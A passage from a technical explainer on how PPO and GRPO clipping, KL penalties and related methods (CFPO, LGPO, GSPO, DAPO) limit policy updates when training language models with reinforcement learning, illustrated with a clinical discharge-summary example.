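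The measured results don't depend on the theorem. The model trained on altered images with GRPO reached 84.45% accuracy on such images, compared with about 25% for models trained only on normal images. A version trained on altered images without reinforcement learning reached 82.27%, so most of the gain didn't require GRPO or its clip.

Even a valid guarantee would cover only the reward, which here scored the quality of the model's reasoning. On normal images, the model trained with GRPO was slightly less accurate than the one trained without it (94.25% vs. 95.43%). Pramana and colleagues suggest that coherent reasoning and correct answers don't always occur together.

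### What mirror learning guarantees

A better theoretical defence of PPO doesn't require a bound on KL. *Mirror Learning* (2022) describes a family of algorithms that maximise expected advantage minus a "drift", a penalty for changing the policy. The drift must never be negative, and at the old policy both its value and its gradient must be zero. PPO fits this description if the drift is defined as the amount by which the unclipped objective exceeds the clipped one.

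In the simplest case, a whole answer counts as one choice. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so its clipped objective is zero too. If a new policy has a clipped objective above zero, its unclipped objective must be at least as high. Here the unclipped objective equals the gain in expected reward, so the new policy earns more reward on average than the old one.

For a sequence of choices, the argument applies separately after every possible text. If the new policy's next choice after each text is, on average, at least as good as the old policy's, the new policy's total expected reward can't be lower. Repeating such updates eventually leads to an optimal policy.

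These proofs assume exact advantages, averages over all possible texts, and a new policy that maximises the objective perfectly. They also assume that the policy can change its choice after one text without affecting its choices after other texts. A language model cannot do this because its parameters are shared, and this sharing also pushes ratios out of range. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes how practical programs replace the exact objective with sample averages, represent the policy with a neural network, and improve it with methods such as gradient ascent.

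The theorem also guarantees improvement without keeping the policy close to where it started. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that mirror learning can include a hard limit, called the neighbourhood, on the distance between successive policies. For PPO, the neighbourhood is the set of all policies, so there is no limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) can therefore hold both that PPO has this guarantee and that its policy can step irreversibly far beyond the clip range. An algorithm that converges to the best policy for a given reward must be able to reach that policy, however far it is from the starting point. For example, if the reward favours half-empty summaries, the improvement the theorem describes moves the model steadily towards writing them.

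Analyses that try to describe real training runs tend to add a limit besides clipping. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) derives bounds for a finite number of steps, but its version of PPO also stops training on a batch once the measured KL divergence passes a threshold.

### A KL penalty limits a different distance

A KL penalty towards the reference model makes the total distance costly. Training then maximises

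$$\text{expected reward}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model doesn't change between batches, so the penalty counts all ten rises in the "penicillin" example. It can also act on the first step after sampling, when the clip cannot.

A change that is large by the clip's measure can be small by the penalty's, and vice versa. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10%, the old policy gives it 12% and the current policy gives it 8%. The ratio to the old policy is 0.67, well outside the clip range, but the KL from the reference is only about 0.002. At the end of the ten-batch drift, the ratio is within range but the KL from the reference is 0.80.

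The penalty isn't a hard bound either, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the better-scoring answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 485 million when $\beta=0.05$. At the smaller value, the penalty hardly restrains the optimal policy, although training may stop long before reaching it. How much a given $\beta$ restrains the policy therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

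### Replacing the clip with a quadratic penalty

Some researchers have replaced the clip with a penalty that pulls an escaped ratio back. Xie and colleagues designed one for games and simulated robots, and Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied it to language models. Each token contributes

$$\rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2$$

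With an advantage of +1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope of this curve is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, and zero at 1.2, where the clip would take effect. At 1.5 the slope is −1.5, so the token's own gradient pushes the ratio back down. The method, CFPO, also slows movement inside the clipping range. But its penalty has no gradient at a ratio of 1, so the first step after sampling is the same as with a clip.

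In their reasoning experiments, Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, without a KL penalty to the reference model. They varied the number of training passes over each batch of answers. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes, and most runs had collapsed by sixteen. CFPO still broke down at sixteen passes with the 1.5B and 7B base models, but stayed stable with the 3B base model. Where training was stable, the two methods had similar accuracy on most tests. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the 1.5B and 7B base models did worse with CFPO and more often left answers incomplete or switched to another language.

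They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a reward model's scores to compare CFPO with RLOO, a clipped method that scores each answer against the others for the same prompt. They ran both methods with and without the KL penalty. In the table, AlpacaEval is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers, adjusted for length, and IFEval measures how well the model follows precise instructions. General skills is the average over six benchmarks.

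| Model | KL penalty | AlpacaEval | IFEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 5.22 | 59.59 | 0.603 |
| Clipped (RLOO) | yes | 7.25 | 47.00 | 0.531 |
| Clipped (RLOO) | no | 8.15 | 44.12 | 0.505 |
| CFPO | yes | 11.26 | 55.64 | 0.577 |
| CFPO | no | 11.55 | 54.20 | 0.572 |

Replacing the clip preserved more general skill than adding the KL penalty did. CFPO without a KL penalty fell 0.031 below the starting average, while the clipped method with a KL penalty fell 0.072 below it. This suggests that how training limits the update from each batch can affect how much a model forgets, even though that limit is not on the distance from the starting model.

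The comparison doesn't show that the quadratic shape is what helped. CFPO raised the reward more slowly, and a clipped run with a lower learning rate or a narrower range might have preserved as much. Çağatan and colleagues used default settings for both methods. They plotted the KL between successive policies but not the total distance from the starting model, so the results can't show whether the CFPO model forgot less because it stayed closer.

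The quadratic penalty also depends on the ratio, which causes problems for rare tokens. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the penalty's gradient can grow without limit as a token's old probability approaches zero. If a token with a positive advantage rises from 0.01% to 1% and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the penalty reverses the usual gradient and multiplies its size by 494, even though the token's probability has risen by less than one percentage point.

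### Does training need the ratio at all?

PPO and GRPO use the importance ratio to correct the weight of older samples and to determine when to clip. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed these uses one at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps, with two updates per batch, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

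GRPO trained about as well without the correction as with it, but became unstable without the clip. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards within a group, ended with a reward of 0.73 without the clip and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. Clipping may therefore matter less when updates are already small.

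The clip never takes effect when GRPO makes only one update per batch. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way, it improved for a while, then moved far from the reference model and collapsed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent this, and the reward fell to zero at around step 900. They didn't test any other coefficient in this setting, but a stronger penalty did stabilise a related method that used neither the ratio nor the clip.

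With the clip active, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO remained stable at sixteen updates per batch, but they split each batch into separate minibatches and used every answer once. Çağatan and colleagues saw collapse at eight to sixteen passes over the same answers, while splitting a batch into as many as eight parts did not by itself cause collapse. Reusing the same answers appears to be riskier than taking more steps on different ones.

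Zhang and colleagues' replacement, LGPO, ignores the old policy and skips answers that the current model already finds very likely. Their reason is that changing a token's probability from $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the KL by at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

A one-point change in probability therefore produces about 25 times as much KL at 99% as at 50%. LGPO drops an answer when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86. With one update per batch, training remained stable under this rule but collapsed within 100 steps when the same share of answers was dropped at random. On four maths benchmarks, LGPO's average score was 26.0 against GRPO's 25.5 for the 3B model, and 34.0 against 33.0 for a 1.5B model. Skipping the old probabilities also cut the time for one pass through the training data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours.

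LGPO doesn't measure distance from any earlier policy, so it doesn't bound drift from the starting model either. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on maths and number puzzles, where a program can check the answer. On discharge summaries, LGPO would skip the answers the model is most confident about, including mistakes that training ought to correct.

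## How does GRPO apply the clip, and what does it leave unlimited?

GRPO clips each token's probability ratio as PPO does, but it computes the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The clip doesn't limit the size of that advantage, so one bad answer in a mostly good group can dominate an update. It also doesn't limit the change in a whole answer's probability, because hundreds of small changes to single tokens can add up without any ratio leaving the clip range.

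### The objective, step by step

PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward it will earn. The critic is often as large as the policy, which makes training expensive, and it has to judge half-written answers although the grader usually scores only finished ones. Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek dropped the critic when they introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the algorithm has five steps:

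1. The old policy writes a group of $G$ answers.
2. A grader gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i$.
4. Every token in the answer receives that same advantage.
5. The program applies the PPO clip to each token separately, using the token's own ratio $\rho_{i,t}$.

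The objective to maximise is then

$$L^{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_G}{G}$$

where answer $i$ contributes

$$L_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\hat D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. Dividing by $T_i$ gives every answer in the group equal weight, so a token in a 250-token summary counts twice as much as one in a 500-token summary. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only through the KL penalty.

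The clip had no effect in GRPO's first results because the DeepSeek researchers took only one update on each batch, so every ratio was 1. They sampled 64 answers per question, and their 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Other settings limited its updates, including a low learning rate and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The paper also describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty measures only drift within that round.

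### One failure among eight summaries

Suppose the old policy writes eight summaries of the pneumonia case. The grader gives 1 to a summary with no unsupported claims and 0 to any other. Seven summaries get 1, and the eighth gets 0 because it mentions a penicillin allergy that isn't in the record. The average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.3307, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{fail}}=\frac{0-0.875}{0.3307}\approx-2.65,\qquad A_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1-0.875}{0.3307}\approx+0.38$$

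The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the one failure weighs as much as the seven successes together. The imbalance grows with group size. A single failure among $G$ answers has an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −7.9 in a group of 64.

Every token in the failed summary gets an advantage of −2.65, including those in its correct sentences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the basic policy-gradient formula.

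Some of the unfair pushes cancel out. If all eight summaries are equally long and open with the same sentence, the seven small pushes up and the one large push down on that sentence add up to zero. But if only the failed summary correctly mentions that the patient needs a repeat kidney test, nothing in the group offsets the push against that statement, so training makes it less likely along with the allergy. Whether this causes lasting overcorrection depends on how often the statement appears in successful summaries of other cases.

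"DeepSeekMath" also describes a version of GRPO in which a grader scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later steps. If each sentence were a step, the allergy error would still lower the advantage of correct sentences before it, but not of those after it.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when scores are continuous, as with the claim-based reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used. If seven summaries score 8.90 and one scores 8.89, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, even though the difference may be grader noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated pole swing-up task, where the spread of scores came to differ between groups by a factor of several hundred. In the 25-step version, standard GRPO did worse than Dr. GRPO, which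 leaves out the division. With pass/fail scores and groups of at most 16, the standard deviation of a mixed group can't fall below 0.24, so the distortion is much smaller.

### Limiting the advantage as well as the ratio

The PPO clip takes effect at the same ratio whatever the size of the advantage. Inside the clip range, the failed summary's tokens therefore keep an advantage seven times as large as that of the other summaries' tokens, starting with the first step after sampling.

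Adam largely cancels the effect of the gradient's overall size, but an answer with an advantage of −2.65 still influences the direction of the step more than one with an advantage of +0.38.

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, limit the product of the ratio and the advantage. Their method, Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization, maximises the average of

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho_tA_t,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha)$$

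A token whose product lies outside the limits contributes no gradient. Huang and colleagues chose symmetric limits after plotting the products for prompts of different difficulty. Prompts that the model mostly got right produced a long tail of large negative values, as in the eight-summary example, and prompts that it mostly got wrong produced a long positive tail.

They set $\alpha$ to 3 for groups of eight answers and 2 for groups of four. With pass/fail scores, the largest possible advantages in such groups are about 2.65 and 1.73, so the limit never acts on the first step. After that, it acts very differently from the ordinary clip, shown here with $\varepsilon=0.2$:

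| Token from | Advantage | PPO clip removes the gradient at | Advantage clipping removes it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful summary | +0.38 | ratios above 1.2 | ratios above 7.9 |
| The failed summary | −2.65 | ratios below 0.8 | ratios above 1.13 |

Advantage clipping allows much larger changes in probability than the PPO clip. A token in a successful summary can become almost eight times as likely before its gradient disappears, and a token in the failed summary can fall towards zero without reaching any limit. If other updates make the invented allergy more than 1.13 times as likely, advantage clipping also removes the gradient that would push its probability back down, while the PPO clip keeps it.

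Despite this, advantage clipping did well on maths. Huang and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each method's best average accuracy during training. Advantage clipping beat ordinary PPO by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points and GRPO by 0.6 to 1.5. The paper gives no margins of error for the small gains over GRPO. Some of the gain over PPO comes from weak baselines. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, PPO at the usual learning rate never improved on its starting accuracy, and halving the rate didn't raise its best score.

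### Rare tokens push hardest

Even when two tokens have the same ratio and advantage, they can affect the update very differently. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the size of a token's gradient, measured at any layer of the network, is roughly proportional to

$$|\rho_tA_t|\,(1-\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t))$$

The second factor is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.01 for one at 99%, because a token that is already nearly certain has little room to become more likely. In the eight-summary example, "penicillin" at 10% in the failed summary would produce a gradient roughly 600 times as large as a routine word at 99% in a successful one.

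Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the model's probabilities in almost the same pattern as updating every token. It also moved the probabilities of tokens above 75% more than updating only those tokens did. In a normal update, slightly under half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 75% became more likely, although the training signal pushed all of them up. These measurements covered ten batches and used plain gradient descent, so the proportions may differ with Adam.

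The effect could help or harm a discharge summary. Drug names and doses may often be less predictable than the words around them, so training would concentrate on the tokens that carry clinical content. But a few surprising words could also cause the model to reword standard sentences that were already correct.

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies, neither of which changes the clip range. One scales down the advantages of unlikely tokens. The other updates the unlikely tokens before the likely ones, so that the second update can repair some of the damage from the first. On the logic puzzles, the first remedy improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over ordinary GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%.

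### Drift within an answer

A token-level clip can miss a large change in a long answer. Suppose a summary has 500 tokens, and each becomes 1% more likely given the text before it. Every ratio is 1.01, far inside a range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the clip removes nothing. But the probability of the whole summary has changed by a factor of

$$1.01^{500}\approx 145$$

Any single summary is so improbable that multiplying its probability by 145 hardly matters. But many similar summaries may become more likely together, which is dangerous. If half-empty summaries made up 0.1% of the model's output and each became 145 times as likely, they would make up 14.5%.

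Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, respond by clipping whole answers. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for each answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is the answer. The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, so answers of different lengths can share one clip range. When $s_i$ passes the limit for its advantage, every token in the answer contributes no gradient.

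GSPO's clipping range has to be much narrower than GRPO's range for single tokens. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. The 500-token summary above has $s_i=1.01$, far outside the GSPO range. GSPO would have stopped reinforcing it when the whole summary was about 1.22 times as likely as before. The limit on the whole answer loosens with length, so the same range allows a 5,000-token answer to become about 7.4 times as likely.

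Zheng and colleagues also object to GRPO's use of ratios as weights. A probability ratio corrects for a changed policy only on average, over many samples from the same distribution, but GRPO usually has just one sample of the next token after any given text. They argue that the resulting noise builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. GSPO instead gives every token in an answer the same weight.

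"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks that the model used for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of subnetworks, while GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also scored higher on maths and programming tests with the same amount of computation. It clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, so the share of clipped tokens doesn't reliably show how well a method learns.

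An outside test suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from its clip rather than its weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports training the same model on maths problems with and without GSPO's answer-level weights, keeping the answer-level clip in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising if the clip range was as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', because most answers that keep their gradient would have weights very close to 1. Developers still use GSPO. For example, *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn several tasks in sequence, uses it at every stage.

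Averaging over an answer can hide a large change in one word, which is a drawback for medical text. If "penicillin" becomes five times as likely while 160 other tokens each become 1% less likely, $s_i$ stays almost exactly 1. Like GRPO, GSPO also gives correct and incorrect sentences in the same answer the same advantage. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) similarly argues that GSPO loses token-level credit, and adds that its tight limits may slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between the segments of a long answer.

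### When a critic is worth its cost

In principle, a critic can assign negative advantage more precisely. If its predicted reward falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the model writes "penicillin allergy", those words get most of the negative advantage and the correct sentences get little. But if the critic predicts badly, the negative advantage goes to the wrong words.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO's and GRPO's methods of estimating advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest on simulated control tasks. Both methods used the same rule for limiting updates, which dropped tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5, so the comparison does not show which clip works better.

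Wei and colleagues varied the batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that in GRPO this term can mean the number of prompts or the number of prompts times the answers to each. Wei and colleagues count answers per update. The table shows their average test scores for GRPO and for PPO with a moderate reliance on the critic's predictions. The maths model had 3 billion parameters, and the terminal model, which did tasks by typing computer commands, had 4 billion.

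| Answers per update | Maths, GRPO | Maths, PPO | Terminal, GRPO | Terminal, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | – | – |
| 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | – | – |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | – | – |
| 128 | – | – | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | – | – |
| 512 | – | – | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | – | – |
| 2,048 | – | – | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | – | – |

PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batch size grew. The maths results are averages over three runs, but each terminal result comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of the gaps in the terminal results.

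Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction. They approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. A critic usually reduces $\nu$, which helps most when $B$ is small. But its errors also lower $c$, and no amount of extra data repairs that. For a simulated runner with 200 actions per attempt, GRPO's $\nu$ was about 4,000. If $c$ is 1, the formula gives a cosine of 0.18 for 128 attempts and 0.71 for 4,096. Wei and colleagues measured these quantities only in the control tasks, where the noise grew with the number of actions. That would fit the terminal results, since those tasks took many steps and GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

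GRPO can outperform PPO when the two are compared at a single setting. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages, using the same rewards and training budget for both methods. GRPO made the correct call 66.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for PPO.

The small-batch result could matter in medicine if clinicians have to grade every summary. With 64 graded summaries per update, PPO could use one summary from each of 64 patients, while GRPO might use eight summaries from each of eight patients. If Wei and colleagues' result carries over to this setting, PPO would learn more from the same amount of grading. But if clinicians only need to check each patient's list of facts once, an automatic grader can score as many summaries as the developer can afford to generate. Batches can then be large even with few patients, and GRPO loses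 little by having no critic.

The critic also needs its own graded answers before the main training starts. In the maths experiments, Wei and colleagues pretrained it on 3,200 answers, as many as the policy saw in an entire run with four answers per update. All the PPO runs shared this critic, but a hospital training one model would have to pay for the extra grading for that model alone. The maths runs also drew on 10,000 different problems, so Wei and colleagues didn't test what happens when cases are scarce.

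## What happens when the clip range is narrowed or widened?

Narrowing the clip range slows training and changes what the model learns. The limit on how much a token's probability can change is proportional to its old probability, so it restricts rare tokens far more than common ones, and training tends to make the model more certain of what it already writes. Raising the upper limit counteracts this and has sometimes improved accuracy in maths experiments, though the gains are modest and differ between models.

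### Rare and common tokens

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 1%. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability above 1.2%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so clipping never applies, even if the probability rises to 99.9% within one batch. Clipping also never limits increases for any other positive-advantage token whose old probability is above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 83%.

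The table shows the limits at which the incentive ends for several old probabilities. The first three columns of limits apply to tokens with a positive advantage, and the last column applies to tokens with a negative advantage.

| Old probability | Upper limit, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | Upper limit, $\varepsilon$ = 0.28 | Upper limit, $\varepsilon$ = 10 | Lower limit, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
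| 1% | 1.2% | 1.28% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 12.8% | none | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% | none | 40% |
| 90% | none | none | none | 72% |

A rare token can still become common over many batches. If its probability rose to the clip limit in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 1% to above 50% at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and 16 at $\varepsilon=0.28$. But the token has to appear in the sampled answers to be reinforced, and at 1% it often won't.

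### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Researchers call it entropy collapse when the average falls close to zero early in training, so that the model writes almost the same answer every time. GRPO then provides little training signal, because identical answers get identical scores.

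*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical case. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was learning to fix software bugs with GRPO and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, its answers became identical, and the spread of rewards dropped to zero. The paper attributes this to the symmetric clip, but the learning rate was also ten times the one used in the DAPO experiments described below, and a single run can't separate their effects.

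The reward can lower entropy without any help from the clip. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss an earlier approximation for the change in entropy after one unclipped update:

$$H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the answers $y$ that the model already favours for a prompt $x$ also score better than average, because the covariance is then positive, and it rises when unusual answers score better. A competent model usually favours its better answers, so learning ordinarily reduces entropy somewhat. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) tracks entropy in both standard GRPO and a strictly on-policy version, in which the clip never acts, and describes entropy collapse as common in GRPO training.

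### DAPO raises only the upper limit

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, set the two ends of the clip range separately. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, which fits the calculation above. Yu and colleagues therefore raised the upper setting to 0.28. They left the lower one at 0.2 because they expected that loosening it would push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. The resulting range was 0.8 to 1.28.

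Entropy stayed much higher with the raised limit than without it, although the paper shows this only as a curve. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38% with the change. The competition has 30 problems, so two percentage points is less than one extra problem per attempt. The complete method reached 50%, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but most of that gain came with other changes. The largest step, from 42% to 50%, came with replacing prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

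Each batch of answers supplied 16 updates in these experiments, so the clip had many chances to take effect. Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, so nothing held the model near its starting point. They warn that entropy can also be too high, which often goes with gibberish and repetition. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the higher upper limit in longer training runs and also found that it helped retain entropy.

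### The two limits have opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain why the two ends of the range behave differently in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. At most positions in a text, a language model strongly favours one token. In a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on school maths, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

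A token with probability near 1 can't rise by 20%, so the tokens that reach the upper limit are nearly always rare ones. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by blocking updates that would have spread probability more widely. The lower limit also acts mainly on rare tokens, but it raises entropy by blocking updates that would have made them even rarer. These effects depend on the model concentrating its probability on a few tokens. When Park and colleagues started from a model with random weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, clipping left entropy roughly constant.

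They then measured the two effects directly. After one ordinary update, they made four copies of the model and the optimiser's internal state, and gave each copy the same second update with no clip limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. Used alone, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.00054 and the upper limit reduced it by 0.00157. The upper limit therefore has the larger effect at a symmetric 0.2, and a small loss of entropy at each update can add up over hundreds of updates.

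Park and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one limit removed at a time. The scores in the table are averages over four maths benchmarks, and the margins are standard deviations over three runs.

| Clip setting | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |
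| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once, but hardly changed how often a single answer was right. Similarly, in a search over 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy correlated with success within 32 attempts but had no clear relation to average accuracy. This distinction matters when people read only one answer.

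*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to updates on tokens with a negative advantage and a high ratio, which PPO's clip doesn't limit. Only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40, so a correct token in a failed answer could be pushed down 40 times as strongly as usual. Limiting these updates as well kept entropy at about 0.39 in a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.036 with ordinary GRPO.

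Here, more clipping preserved entropy. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' account because the added limit, like the lower limit, removes updates that would reduce the probability of tokens with negative advantages. "Wider" and "narrower" are therefore too crude as descriptions, since the effect on entropy depends on which updates the limit removes.

### DeepSeek-R1 set the range to 10

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the widest setting of any well-known model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that $\varepsilon$ was set to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage. The paper explains that a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

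Taken literally, the setting allows the probability ratio to range from −9 to 11. The lower limit has no effect, because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. A token at 1% can rise to 11% before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, and a token that starts above about 9% has no upper limit, so for most purposes this is training without a clip.

The missing lower limit is less drastic than it sounds, because the downward push scales with the ratio and so weakens as a token's probability falls. The article's formula uses the ratio for a whole answer, although its explanation refers to tokens. If the training program also used the whole-answer ratio, an upper limit of 11 would be much tighter than if it applied to each token, because a 500-token answer would reach it when each token became about 0.5% more likely.

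Other settings did little to limit how far the policy moved. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. They did, however, split 8,192 answers into 16 minibatches and use each answer for only one update.

With these settings, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0% over this stage, and the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. A very wide range therefore doesn't necessarily damage factual recall. But the main article gives no results for other values of $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't show whether 10 was better than 0.2 or 0.28. Park and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that it was, since removing only the lower limit produced their lowest scores. However, their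 differences were small enough to be due to chance, and they didn't report removing both limits together.

### The best upper limit depends on the model

Many developers have copied DAPO's upper clip setting of 0.28. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this value suits other models by varying the setting from 0.20 to 0.32. The study used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, and measured their accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

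The 4B model improved gradually as the clip limit rose and did best at 0.32, the highest value tested. The 8B model showed no steady trend and did best at 0.28. Liu and colleagues suggest that a "scaling law" may link the limit and performance in small models, but one model and a few settings are weak evidence for a law. They report the results only as learning curves. In the same setting, ordinary training improved these models by only about two percentage points, so differences between clip ranges would be hard to detect.

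Raising the clip limit to 0.28 slowed the loss of entropy in instruction-trained models and improved their accuracy, but in base models it barely affected entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens were being clipped, so widening the range could directly affect few of them.

Liu and colleagues also found that the words the clip affected most at 0.2 were often connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can turn an argument in a new direction. At 0.28 the clip affected fewer tokens, mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma. A fixed clip range can therefore restrict different kinds of words in different models, which is one reason for rules that vary the range by token or prompt.

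### Random rewards as a test of the clip

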